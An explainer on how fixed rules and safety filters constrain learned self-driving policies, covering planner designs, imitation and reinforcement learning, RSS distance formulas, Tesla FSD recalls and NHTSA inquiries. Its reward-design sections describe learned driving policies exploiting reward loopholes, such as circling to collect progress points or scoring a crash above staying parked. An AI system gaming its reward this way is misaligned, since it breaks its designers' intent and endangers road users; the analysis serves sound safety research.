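# Fixed rules around learned driving policies: how hard limits keep self-driving software from extreme behaviour

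## Learned driving and the rules placed around it

A self-driving vehicle uses software to steer, accelerate and brake. The central part of that software is the driving policy, which decides what the vehicle does next based on what it perceives. Engineers once wrote most of the policy by hand, but they increasingly train it on recordings of people driving or by trial and error in simulation. Training can produce habits that nobody intended, such as passing far too close to a cyclist or waiting indefinitely behind a parked van. Many developers therefore add written rules that limit what the trained part may do.

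"Extreme behaviour" means driving much more aggressively or timidly than a careful driver would in the same scene. "Extremist behaviour" is an informal phrase for the same thing. It has no settled technical definition and nothing to do with politics.

### From sensors to steering

Suppose a self-driving car is following another car towards a junction when the traffic light changes from yellow to red. Hu (2025), in *Technical Speaking* for the robotaxi developer Motional, describes the traditional sequence as sensing, perception, tracking, prediction and planning. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) record the scene. Perception software identifies the car ahead, a pedestrian on the kerb and the red light. Tracking follows each moving object over time to determine its speed and heading, and prediction estimates where it will be over the next few seconds.

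The planner then chooses a trajectory, a planned path with a position and speed for each moment of those few seconds. Here the trajectory should slow the car to a halt at the stop line. A controller turns the trajectory into commands for the steering and brakes. The robotaxi company Waymo presented ChauffeurNet, an experimental planning network, in *Learning to Drive* (2018). ChauffeurNet's trajectory consisted of ten future points, and a separate low-level controller worked out the steering and acceleration needed to follow them. A learned planner like ChauffeurNet is a driving policy, or the part of one that chooses path and speed, and developers obtain it by training.

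A modular system is made of separately developed stages. If the car runs a red light, engineers can inspect the data passed between stages to find out whether perception missed the light or the planner failed to respond to it. According to Hu, the drawbacks are that each stage passes on only the information its engineers selected, and that small errors in early stages grow in later ones.

*End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) defines an end-to-end system as one that takes in raw sensor data, produces a plan or control commands, and is differentiable throughout. Because the system is differentiable, training can trace an error in the final driving back through the whole network and adjust every part together. In a modular system, each stage has its own target, such as accuracy in detecting objects, and a better score on that target may not lead to better driving.

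Chen and colleagues point out that an end-to-end network can still produce intermediate outputs. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design somewhere in the middle. Its components exchange embeddings (long lists of numbers in which a network encodes a scene), but they also output explicit objects and road features, partly so that onboard software can check the plan. Software can check a rule such as "keep clear of pedestrians" only if some part of the system outputs the pedestrians' positions. If a network turns pixels straight into a steering angle, a written rule can constrain little except that angle.

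### Learning from drivers and learning from rewards

Imitation learning trains a network to copy recorded drivers. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, the network proposes an action for each recorded moment, a loss function measures how far that action is from what the human did, and training reduces the average gap. In *SafetyNet*, Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021) trained a planner this way on 300 hours of driving in Palo Alto and San Francisco. Their loss added up the differences between the planned and human position and heading at each time step, plus penalties on sharp curvature and on jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes, which passengers feel as a jolt).

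The network copied recorded driving more closely when it was trained on more of it. Its average error at a four-second horizon fell from 2.52 metres with 5 hours of training data to 1.18 metres with 300 hours. These errors were measured against recorded driving, where the network's mistakes have no consequences. The same team noted that collisions in closed-loop tests, where the car's actions change what happens next, were not falling quickly as they added data.

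In reinforcement learning, the software learns by trial and error rather than by copying a driver. It acts, receives a numerical reward or penalty, and over many attempts shifts towards actions that earn higher rewards. A simple scheme might add points for progress along the route and subtract many for a collision. MIT Technology Review's *The technique that taught AI to play Go* (2019) explained that the machine has to make mistakes while it learns, and that a mistake in a car can kill someone. Developers therefore do nearly all of this training in simulation.

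In a survey last revised in August 2024, Chen and colleagues found no report of end-to-end training by reinforcement learning that was competitive with imitation. That finding now seems out of date as a guide to what developers use. Hu describes closed-loop training with explicit rewards for safety, comfort and obedience to traffic rules, and Waymo said in December 2025 that it trains its driver by reinforcement learning in a simulator, with a second model, the Critic, evaluating the driving.

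*RAD*, by Gao, Chen and colleagues, combines imitation with reinforcement learning to train an end-to-end driver. The training uses 3D Gaussian splatting, a technique that rebuilds real scenes from images so that software can render them from new viewpoints as the car moves. The researchers chose this over real roads, where training would be dangerous and costly, and over game-style simulators, whose images differ from real ones and whose other road users behave naively.

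### Hard and soft constraints

A hard constraint is a limit that no plan may break, whatever the benefit. For example, a car must stop at a red light even if it is running late. A soft constraint is a limit that a plan may break for a penalty. Smooth braking is a soft constraint because passengers dislike sudden stops, but the planner should still brake hard if a child runs into the road.

In the usual mathematical form, the planner looks for the trajectory τ with the lowest total cost

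C(τ) = w₁ × delay + w₂ × jerk + …

among those trajectories that satisfy every hard constraint. The weights w₁ and w₂ express how much each soft constraint matters. Raising w₂ gives a gentler ride, and some large enough saving in time can still outweigh it. A hard constraint has no weight. It removes trajectories from the comparison altogether.

Vitelli and colleagues' system uses both hard and soft limits. It labels as infeasible any trajectory that runs a red light or a stop sign, violates another road user's right of way, leaves the drivable surface, fails a collision check or exceeds the vehicle's physical limits. The system penalises jerk during training, then checks the finished plan against a fixed bound on jerk. For comfort, this bound is usually tighter than the vehicle physically needs. Engineers can therefore apply a hard limit, a soft one or both to the same quantity.

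Some designs rank their rules in several levels of priority. The World Economic Forum (2017) described the approach of nuTonomy, then running a pilot taxi service in Singapore, as a hierarchy with "don't hit pedestrians" at the top, followed by avoiding other vehicles and then objects. Maintaining speed and staying on the right side of the centreline ranked lower, and in an emergency the car would give up a comfortable ride first.

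Hard constraints are particularly useful where human drivers set a poor example. People often roll through stop signs, and a network that copies them will do the same. Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, uses this case to argue that developers have to enforce the full stop because a network won't learn it by imitating people.

### Where a rule can act

A rule can take effect before the learned planner chooses what to do at a red light. Chen and colleagues describe planners in which a conventional algorithm generates candidate trajectories and a learned cost function is used to select the lowest-cost one. If engineers delete every candidate that crosses the stop line on red, the planner cannot select one. Vitelli and colleagues build a narrower limit into the planner itself. Their network outputs only jerk and curvature for each time step, and a fixed formula limits those values to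 what the vehicle can physically do, then calculates the resulting speeds and positions. This keeps physically impossible manoeuvres out of the plan but does not exclude illegal ones.

A rule can also act after the planner proposes a trajectory. A separate component, the safety filter, checks the trajectory and blocks or changes it if it breaks a hard constraint. The filter and the written rules it enforces can be called the rule layer. In this arrangement, the learned planner handles ordinary driving and the rule layer intervenes only when a check fails.

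Finally, developers can build the rule into training. For ChauffeurNet, Waymo's researchers altered the middle of recorded driving paths, which produced artificial collisions with other objects and kerbs, and added losses that discouraged such collisions. Hu's rewards for obeying traffic rules serve the same purpose. But training only gives the network a tendency, perhaps a very strong one, to follow a rule such as stopping at red lights. A strict limit still requires a check on board the vehicle to enforce the rule after training.

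### From written planners to learned ones

Older planners consisted almost entirely of written rules. Engineers designed the cost function by hand, and the software searched for the trajectory that minimised it. When the car handled a situation badly, the engineers added a term or adjusted the weights. Vitelli and colleagues call this process expensive and hard to carry over to new places. Hu adds that rules conflict and interact in ways their writers did not foresee, so each new rule makes the system harder to debug.

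Balajee Kannan, Motional's vice-president of autonomy, described to Tech Brew (2025) a car that needs to turn left at a light where traffic is backed up. A human driver might move into the turning lane early, or carry on past the junction and turn later. A rule-based planner tries to merge at the same spot as always, within a small window. Its rules aren't exactly wrong, but they are suited to a road with less traffic.

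Machine learning came to planning later than to perception. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, told the investment firm a16z that neural networks for images gave the company a big boost around 2012 and 2013 but had limited success beyond perception. That changed from about 2017 with transformers, the network design behind modern language models. Transformers are good at predicting sequences, and the movements of road users are sequences. Wayve, a British company, began the same year with a more radical plan. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, told Sequoia Capital that the company had proposed replacing the hand-engineered components with end-to-end learning.

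In 2018, Waymo researchers trained a neural network called ChauffeurNet to imitate the equivalent of about 60 days of expert driving. With imitation alone, the simulated car got stuck behind a parked vehicle and could not recover after being pushed off its line on a curve. When the researchers added artificial collisions and extra losses to the training, the network handled both situations, and it later drove a minivan around a private test track. Waymo still used its existing planner on public roads. The company described that planner as a combination of machine learning and "explicit reasoning", while The Register's *Waymo presents ChauffeurNet, a neural net designed to copy human driving* called it "mostly rule-based".

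Others adopted learned planners sooner. Niendorf and Agon reported in *Deploying a Machine-Learned Planner for Autonomous Vehicles in San Francisco* that Woven Planet, the Toyota subsidiary where Vitelli and colleagues worked, had made a learned planner the default on its test vehicles in San Francisco and Palo Alto.

By August 2026 Waymo's account had changed a great deal. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo rejects the old collection of specialised modules as unmaintainable at scale and favours fewer, larger models. It also insists on an independent layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo calls this layer "AI-based" and says it draws on reinforcement learning, so the safeguards around a learned planner are not all hand-written rules.

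Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that purely end-to-end systems had not met the company's safety bar at its scale of operation. Axios names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies going further towards end-to-end driving, and observes that the standards Waymo recommends would favour a firm with Waymo's head start. Thirumalai's statement is useful evidence of what Waymo found in its own system, but it cannot show how a competitor's network will behave.

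Both approaches in this dispute have weaknesses. Written rules are predictable because an engineer can read one and know what the car will do when it applies, but nobody can write a rule for every scene. Learned planners cover far more scenes but can go wrong in ways nobody wrote down. According to Gadd's *Understanding and controlling deviations from required behaviour*, an incomplete rulebook leads the vehicle into situations its writers never considered, while a learned policy may deviate when the road differs from its training data.

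*Delphi’s Autonomous Driving Playing by the Rules with AI*, an undated page from when the car-parts supplier Aptiv was still called Delphi, made an early proposal that rules should govern basic safe operation and AI should handle scenes that no rule covered. "You can’t always predict how a neural net will fill the gaps," the company's technology chief, Glen De Vos, conceded, so a further rule would bring the car to a safe stop whenever it did not recognise something. He thought that the combination could "basically cover everything". That seems too hopeful, because the stopping rule works only if the software can tell that it has failed to recognise something, and a network can misread a scene with full confidence.

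## What counts as extreme behaviour, and how learning produces it

A passenger can usually tell when a car is driving badly, but software has to compare a number with a limit. No single number covers both cutting in front of a cyclist and sitting at an empty junction for a minute, so engineers use several measurements, most of them simple combinations of distance, speed and time.

### Measuring aggressive and timid driving

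Time to collision is the distance between two vehicles divided by the speed at which that distance is shrinking. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) is 30 metres behind another travelling at 15. The distance shrinks by 5 metres every second, so the time to collision is six seconds if neither car changes speed or direction.

Time to collision doesn't detect tailgating. If both cars travel at 20 metres per second, the distance between them isn't shrinking, so the time to collision is infinite even if they are only five metres apart. The following gap, which is that distance divided by the rear car's speed, does detect it. Here the gap is a quarter of a second, too short for anyone to react if the front car brakes. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas that the driver-assistance company Mobileye published, also takes into account how hard each car can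 brake.

Braking and jerk describe how rough the driving is. A car that builds up to braking at 3 metres per second squared over one second has a jerk of 3 metres per second cubed. If it reaches the same braking in a fifth of a second, the jerk is 15 metres per second cubed. Clearance is the distance the car leaves when it passes a pedestrian or cyclist. It has to be judged together with speed, because a metre may be enough at walking pace but is frightening at 50 km/h. Speeding is measured by how far the car exceeds the limit and for how long. Engineers can count other violations, such as red lights entered or solid lines crossed, per thousand kilometres.

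A parked car scores perfectly on all of these measures because it never tailgates, brakes hard or runs a red light, so timid driving needs its own measures. These include seconds spent stationary with a clear path and right of way, braking with nothing ahead, driving far slower than surrounding traffic, and the number of vehicles held up behind. Timid driving can also be dangerous, because a driver behind doesn't expect the car in front to stop when the road ahead is clear.

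Fleet-wide figures tend to leave out behaviour such as holding up traffic. California requires developers to report miles per disengagement, counting a disengagement whenever the automated mode switches off or a safety driver takes over. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, note that this figure ignores how difficult the roads were and how serious the averted outcome would have been. A safety driver who takes over early also lowers miles per disengagement and raises miles per collision. Both figures count only distance and one kind of event, so a fleet could hold up traffic all day without affecting its miles per collision.

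### Why a threshold depends on the scene

A car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, when a child steps into the road 15 metres ahead. Stopping in distance d from speed v takes a constant deceleration of v²/(2d), which here is about 6.4 metres per second squared. Braking that hard would be extreme on an empty road, but here it is the least that would avoid hitting the child. If the car braked at a comfortable 2 metres per second squared, it would still be doing more than 40 km/h when it reached her.

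A fixed limit on braking could forbid the hard stop needed to avoid hitting a child, while allowing the car to brake too gently and kill them. It is more useful to compare how hard the car braked with how hard it needed to brake. On an empty road it doesn't need to brake at all, so any hard stop is excessive. When a child is in front of the car, the same stop isn't excessive, and the problem would be braking too little. Similarly, waiting thirty seconds is normal at a red light but extreme at a green light with a clear junction.

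Engineers could also record many people driving in similar scenes and flag anything the car does that falls in the outermost one per cent of human behaviour. But on a road where most people speed, speeding would then pass as normal and keeping to the limit might look timid. The definition therefore refers to a careful driver rather than an average one, and any statistical comparison also needs a count of legal violations. That count can mislead too, because breaking a rule is occasionally the safer choice.

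Scene-dependent thresholds also have a drawback, because the software must identify what is in the scene before it can calculate how the car should respond. If it fails to detect the child, it will calculate that no braking is required and treat continuing at 50 km/h as moderate.

### A reward that pays for risk

Reinforcement learning can produce aggressive driving even when the training works exactly as intended. Suppose the reward gives a car 20 points for the time it saves by pulling out into a small gap in traffic, and subtracts 1,000 points for a crash. If p is the probability of a crash, the expected gain from pulling out is

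20 − 1,000p

and this is positive whenever p is below 0.02. A planner trained to maximise its points will pull out at any crash risk below 2 per cent. (This assumes that the car keeps the 20 points even if it crashes. If it loses them, the threshold is 20/1,020, or 1.96 per cent.)

A car that took fifty such chances at just under that risk could expect about one crash. The acceptable risk of 2 per cent comes from dividing the value of the time by the penalty for the crash. No engineer wrote it down, and a designer who chose the two numbers separately might never notice it. To bring the acceptable risk down to one in a million, the designer would have to raise the penalty to 20 million points.

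Knox and colleagues looked for this problem in published research. They wrote eight sanity checks for reward functions and applied them to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. They studied ten of the publications in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers for information the papers left out.

One check compares the total reward a car earns for staying parked with the total it earns for driving well and then crashing halfway to its destination. Presumably everyone would rather the car stayed parked. Nine of the ten papers gave enough information to calculate both totals, and in seven of those nine the trip with the crash scored higher.

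A reward function can score a car that crashes above one that stays parked. Suppose a car earns 100 points for completing a journey, awarded steadily along the way, and loses 20 for a crash. A car that crashes halfway collects 50 points, loses 20 and finishes with 30, while a parked car finishes with 0.

The two remaining reward functions ranked the trips correctly, so the researchers asked how much risk each function would tolerate. They looked for the success rate p at which driving and staying parked have equal value:

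G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

where G is the total reward for a trip. If success earns 100 points, parking earns 0 and a halfway crash earns −200, then p is two-thirds. The reward favours driving as long as the car completes more than two trips for every crash. With journeys of ten kilometres, that amounts to one crash every 25 kilometres.

Knox and colleagues converted all nine functions into kilometres per crash in this way and compared them with estimates for American drivers. Even under the strictest function, a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old would have counted as acceptable.

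These results describe the reward functions, and the trained cars may have driven better or worse than those functions encouraged. One of the nine functions came from work on a racing video game, where real-world standards don't fit. The calculation also counts future rewards at full value, although nearly all the papers discounted them during training. The sample is academic research up to about 2021, so we can't tell from it what rewards commercial developers use today. But the check needs only the reward function's weights, so any developer can run it before training starts.

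### Rewards for looking like a good driver

Another check is for reward shaping, which means adding points for behaviour that the designer expects to lead to good driving. Reward shaping was clearly present in 13 of the 19 publications, where cars earned points for staying near the centre of the lane, keeping away from other vehicles, overtaking, steering straight or not changing lanes.

Each of these is sensible advice that sometimes fails. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages the car from moving away from an erratic driver. One research team acknowledged that its cars took poor lines around a track partly because it rewarded them for staying near the centre. Knox and colleagues repeat a standard textbook recommendation to reward the outcome people want, such as arriving without a collision, and let the software learn how to achieve it.

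The case for shaping is that extra points along the way speed up learning, because a drive lasting many minutes otherwise gives the software little feedback until it ends. Knox and colleagues accept this argument if the designers can guarantee that the extra points don't change which policies are best. None of the eight papers with shaped rewards that they studied closely discussed such a guarantee.

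The remaining checks deal with other gaps between the score and the driving people want. A car may find a loophole, such as going round in circles to collect points for progress without arriving. If the reward omits passenger comfort, the car may accelerate and brake violently to save a few seconds. A reward can also count the same harm twice, for instance by penalising both collisions and repair costs.

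All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. This catches blatant failures, which probably explains why the review found no catastrophic loopholes. But the adjusted weights may suit only the conditions in which the team tested them. Only one of the ten papers studied in detail fully described its reward and the settings around it, so outsiders can't easily find such problems.

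### A safety weight that stops the car

Raising the crash penalty to prevent reckless driving can make a car too cautious to move. In the earlier example of the car waiting to pull out, saving time earns 20 points, and the crash penalty might be raised to 20 million. Because sensors are imperfect and other drivers are unpredictable, the car's estimate of the crash risk never reaches zero. If it never falls below one in 100,000, the expected penalty for pulling out is always at least 200 points, ten times the benefit, so the car waits indefinitely.

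The same thing can happen during training. An untrained policy crashes constantly, so a heavy crash penalty quickly teaches it to stay still. It then gathers no experience of driving and never becomes good enough to earn more reward by driving than by staying still. Knox and colleagues describe this as a possible argument against demanding human-level safety in the reward, but they don't think it justifies a permanently low penalty.

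For example, if a beginner crashes on one trip in ten and each successful trip earns 100 points, driving scores better than staying parked only if the penalty for a crash is below 900 points. A penalty just under 900 therefore lets the beginner practise, but the finished policy could still crash on almost one trip in ten and score better than a parked car.

Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small crash penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves. Other researchers leave crash risk out of the reward and train the policy to keep that risk below a separate limit. With any of these methods, the car can still misjudge danger on the road. It will be timid under a strict penalty if it overestimates the danger, and reckless under almost any penalty if it underestimates it.

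### What imitation copies

Imitation learning needs no reward, so it avoids these calculations. But it can produce extreme behaviour in other ways, most simply by copying bad driving, such as rolling stops. Suppose 60 of 100 recorded drivers roll through a stop sign at 10 km/h and the other 40 stop. If the loss is the squared difference in speed, the prediction with the lowest average loss is 6 km/h. The network would roll through the sign at a speed no recorded driver chose, and a full stop would have a higher average loss.

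Developers can remove violations from the recordings, but they need software to find them. That software has to contain a definition of a violation, so in practice the developers are applying a written rule to the training data instead of to the car.

Small steering errors compound because each one changes what the car sees next. Human drivers mostly stay near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few examples of a car drifting towards the kerb. A network that steers slightly wrong enters a position that rarely appears in its training data, steers worse there, and moves even further from the situations it was trained on. Researchers call such unfamiliar scenes "out of distribution". ChauffeurNet's early failure to recover from a push was an example.

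A simple model shows how much recovery matters. Suppose a network makes T decisions in a row, with a small probability ε of an error at each one. If it recovers immediately from each error, the expected number of bad decisions is εT. If every decision after the first error is also bad, an error halfway through the drive makes half the decisions bad, and the expected number is roughly εT²/2. At ten decisions per second for one minute, T is 600. With an error rate of one in 10,000, the expected number of bad decisions is 0.06 with immediate recovery and about 18 without recovery. Real cars fall somewhere between these cases, but the model explains why a network can match recorded driving closely and still crash when it controls the car.

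A network may also copy a correlation instead of a cause. For example, a recording of a driver waiting at a red light for 30 seconds, sampled ten times a second, contains 300 moments. In 299 of them, the driver keeps the car stopped because the light is red. But the network can predict the driver's action in all 299 with the rule "if the car is stopped, stay stopped", without using the light. A car that follows this rule on the road will not move again after its first stop.

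The mistake is hard to spot when developers compare the car's decisions with recordings, because the rule is right more than 99 per cent of the time. More recordings of the same kind don't help much, because they contain the same correlation. Developers have to add examples that separate the two explanations, or let the car act in simulation and learn from the consequences of sitting still.

### What Tesla designed, what drivers selected and what remains unknown

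These causes are much easier to separate in an equation than in a car on the road. One example is Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance system, which steers, brakes and changes lanes while a person in the driving seat supervises. Some of FSD's documented rule violations had causes other than training, even though Tesla relies heavily on learned driving.

Tesla deliberately designed FSD's rolling stop, though it looked just like a habit picked up from human drivers. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022), the function let a car pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) without stopping first. It worked only if the FSD profile settings enabled it, the car was approaching at less than 5.6 mph, and visibility was good. The area also had to be clear of relevant moving cars, pedestrians and cyclists, and every road entering the junction needed a speed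 limit of 30 mph or less. If any condition failed, the car would stop fully.

Tesla introduced the function in October 2020. The company met the US safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), twice in January 2022 and then decided to disable rolling stops through a software update. The recall covered 53,822 vehicles, and Tesla knew of no collisions or injuries connected with the function. The software was following written conditions that permitted an illegal manoeuvre, and a rule layer does not protect against violations that its designers have allowed.

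A year later, Fortune (2023) reported a recall of 362,758 vehicles because FSD could behave unsafely around intersections and did not always follow speed limits. The examples again included failing to stop completely, along with driving straight on from a turn-only lane. Fortune's account doesn't establish whether these failures came from training, written code or a misread sign, so they are weak evidence for any of the causes described above.

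The driver's choice of profile also affects how the car drives. In October 2025, Tesla introduced a profile called "Mad Max" and promised "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than the existing Hurry profile, according to the release note reproduced in SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention*. Some drivers said on social media that cars in this mode could exceed posted limits. Claims Journal (2025) reported that NHTSA had asked Tesla for more information and that the agency held the human driver fully responsible for obeying traffic law.

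Tesla designed its "Mad Max" profile for drivers who want to go faster, but selecting it doesn't set a specific speed. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026) that Tesla removed the driver's maximum-speed setting when it released version 14. Five profiles replaced it, from "Sloth" to "Mad Max", and each controls both speed and how often the car overtakes or changes lanes. The profiles' behaviour has changed between updates. Some owners complained that the Standard profile was too fast, while others found that Mad Max drove below the speed limit.

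Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, has rejected calls to bring back the maximum-speed setting, and the company is training FSD to suit its occupants' preferences. Drivers can therefore choose a driving profile but not a maximum speed. If the car speeds, the profile is part of the reason, but an outsider can't tell how much of the rest comes from training.

*Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that a Belgian road-safety group found that FSD exceeded the limit in most of the 30 km/h zones tested around Brussels and tried to pass cyclists where this was illegal. The European Transport Safety Council argued in *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) that the EU should reject two speed-related functions in the system. The council was objecting to functions that Tesla offers, not to speeding that a network has learned.

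### The federal investigation of traffic violations

NHTSA opened its broadest inquiry into rule-breaking by FSD on 7 October 2025. The opening document, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), covers about 2.88 million vehicles and lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes or fires and 23 injuries, with no deaths.

Most of the reports fall into two groups. In the first, cars entered junctions against a red light. Companies filed six mandatory crash reports in which a car did this and then collided, and four of those collisions caused injuries. At least some of the cars had apparently come to a full stop before driving through the red light. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. In the second group, cars entered oncoming lanes, crossed double yellow lines or tried to turn the wrong way into a road despite the signs.

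Many of these reports are complaints from drivers, which NHTSA had not yet verified. The reports also don't measure how often FSD breaks the law per mile. But some cars reportedly moved into an opposing lane with little warning or time for the driver to intervene, so supervision may be a poor substitute for a limit in the software.

The cause had still not been established that December. By then NHTSA (2025) had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports, and it wrote to Tesla to ask for the failure mechanism. For every crash, it requested a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation, including the colour of light the system had detected, what the map data indicated and the car's planned action.

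Those details would also show whether a written rule could have helped. A rule against running red lights can stop a car whose software detects a red light and plans to go anyway, but not one whose software has classified the light as green. Tesla's answers were due on 19 January 2026. Without them, nobody outside the company can tell whether FSD learned to run red lights, misread them or followed a faulty written instruction.

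The investigation began as a preliminary evaluation, which can lead to a fuller engineering analysis. Earlier in 2026, Electrek described it as separate from an inquiry into FSD crashes in poor visibility, which NHTSA had just upgraded to an engineering analysis. In October 2026, La Opinión's *Tesla enfrenta nuevas dudas por sus robotaxis en zonas escolares* (2026) still listed the review of red-light and wrong-lane incidents among Tesla's regulatory problems and mentioned no finding or recall from it.

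That month NHTSA also began to consider a petition about Tesla's robotaxis. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) records an allegation that they exceed the speed limit in active school zones, with four incidents and no crashes among an estimated 1,000 vehicles. The agency has until 21 January 2027 to decide whether to open a defect investigation. If the allegation is correct, a private owner's choice of profile can't explain the speeding, but a setting that Tesla chose for its fleet could.

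The public may not learn the causes of a crash even when NHTSA collects the evidence. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) describes three further fatal US crashes in which one of Tesla's two driver-assistance systems was reportedly active. Redactions in the federal records of such crashes limit what anyone outside NHTSA and Tesla can learn about them.

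## Writing driving rules as limits a computer can check

Some traffic rules, such as "stop at red lights" and "obey the speed limit", are almost ready for software because they refer to things a car can measure. *Metrics and Assumptions in Safety Assurance* (2020), a set of slides about standards for automated driving, calls these explicit rules. It contrasts them with implicit rules, such as "keep a safe distance" and "don't cut off other drivers", which people apply flexibly and which vary between cultures. A computer can check an implicit rule only after somebody has defined it in measurable terms, such as how many metres are safe at a given speed.

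### Deriving a safe following distance

Mobileye's RSS model aims for a car that never causes a collision and can cope with reasonable mistakes by other drivers. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) rule out the broader guarantee that the car will never be in a collision. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with vehicles on every side, can't stop all of them from hitting it, and could avoid that risk only by staying parked.

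One of its five basic rules is not to hit anyone from behind. To turn this rule into a distance, suppose the front car is travelling at speed v_f and suddenly brakes at b_max, the hardest braking that the rear car has to allow for. The front car then travels v_f²/(2·b_max) before it stops.

The rear car is travelling at v_r and starts to brake after a response time ρ (rho). In the worst case, it accelerates at a during that time, covering a distance of v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² and reaching a speed of v_r + ρ·a. It then brakes at b_min, the least braking the rule requires, and travels a further (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min).

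The gap at the start has to cover the difference between the two cars' distances:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

If a slow car is following a much faster one, the result can be negative, in which case d is set to zero. The car passes the test if the measured gap is at least d.

The formula only has to compare the places where the cars stop, because b_max is larger than b_min. Once both cars are braking and their speeds are equal, the front car loses speed faster, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the beginning or at the end.

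Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 metres per second squared. The rear car covers 10.25 metres while responding and 55.1 metres while braking, and the front car covers 25 metres. The required gap is about 40 metres, or about two seconds of driving at that speed.

If b_min is 6 instead of 4, the rear car needs only 36.75 metres to brake and the required gap falls to 22 metres. Other changes to the starting values also have large effects:

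| Assumption changed | Required gap at 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4 | 22.0 m |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8 | 45.4 m |
| Response takes 1 second instead of 0.5 | 56.5 m |
| Front car could stop instantly | 65.4 m |

So a hard constraint can be strictly enforced and still depend heavily on numbers that somebody chose, and a poor choice can be dangerous. Suppose a car keeps the 22-metre gap, but the road is wet and it can brake at only 4 metres per second squared. If everything else happens as in the worst case, it will hit the stopped car in front at about 44 km/h, even though it obeyed the distance rule until the front car braked.

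### The duty to respond

The gap can become too short through no fault of the rear car, for example when another driver merges in front of it. Under RSS, the situation is dangerous whenever the gap is below d. During the response time, the rear car may then do anything except accelerate at more than a. After that, it must brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it has stopped and the gap is still too short, it must stay stopped.

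This doesn't usually mean an emergency stop. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and the front car has merged 25 metres ahead, but the first set of numbers requires 40. If the rear car holds its speed for half a second and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the gap becomes safe after about two-thirds of a second of braking. By then the car has slowed to about 62 km/h. Slowing down helps mainly by reducing the required distance, since the gap itself has grown by less than a metre.

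When several vehicles are nearby, the software calculates the highest acceleration each one permits and stays within the lowest of these limits. This works because the duties in RSS never conflict in the simple case of cars following one another. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain that if a car also had to speed up whenever someone approached quickly from behind, it might have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

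*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a computer-checked proof that cars obeying the rules for this front-to-back case don't collide. The proof depends on the assumptions about braking and response time, so it doesn't apply when the car in front brakes harder than b_max.

### Who chooses the numbers

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think regulators should set the parameters, because the numbers determine what each driver may assume about everyone else. They would allow different values for wet or icy roads, and for robotic cars that respond faster than people.

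The main standard on the subject, IEEE 2846, doesn't supply those values. The engineering association IEEE published it in April 2022. A presentation on the final draft, IEEE (2022), describes a list of driving situations and the assumptions a safety model must consider in each. When a car follows another vehicle, for instance, the model must include an upper limit on how hard the vehicle ahead will brake. The presentation shows this limit as a symbol, β_max, without a number.

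A developer could therefore consider every assumption on the list and still choose unsuitable values. A companion document from IEEE (2024) covers how to find and validate values for a particular setting. IEEE's *WG*, the page of the working group responsible for both documents, states that the standard doesn't cover errors in perception and prediction or guarantee the safety of the whole system.

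Mobileye had a strong influence on the standard. The working group started from RSS, according to Tom's Hardware's *IEEE to Develop Standard for AV Decision-Making Based on Mobileye RSS*. Its chair, Jack Weast, worked for Mobileye's owner, Intel, and was also Mobileye's vice-president for automated vehicle standards, according to IEEE Spectrum's *ieee standard for autonomous vehicles*. But Mobileye couldn't settle the text alone. Weast told Fierce Electronics, in *New safety standard governs self-driving cars*, that about 30 members had adopted the standard, with one vote per organisation. He called it a "minimum bar and baseline" on which governments could build local rules.

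Some regulations already specified braking values. The IEEE presentation cites a German regulation that lets a car assume the vehicle in front brakes at no more than 10 metres per second squared. Using that figure for b_max in the earlier example adds five metres to the required gap. The presentation also cites a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, which classes any braking demand above 5 metres per second squared as an emergency manoeuvre. In January 2022, the working group knew of no other such assumptions in regulation.

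American regulators are at an earlier stage. Land Line's *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that NHTSA has begun a three-year partnership to gather data and create a national performance standard for automated vehicles.

### NVIDIA's Safety Force Field

The chip company NVIDIA developed an alternative to RSS called the Safety Force Field. *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee and colleagues, 2019) derives it from one principle instead of RSS's five rules. Every road user has a safety procedure, which for a car means braking firmly to a stop while straightening up or following the lane. The car must begin this procedure, or do something at least as good, before it is too late.

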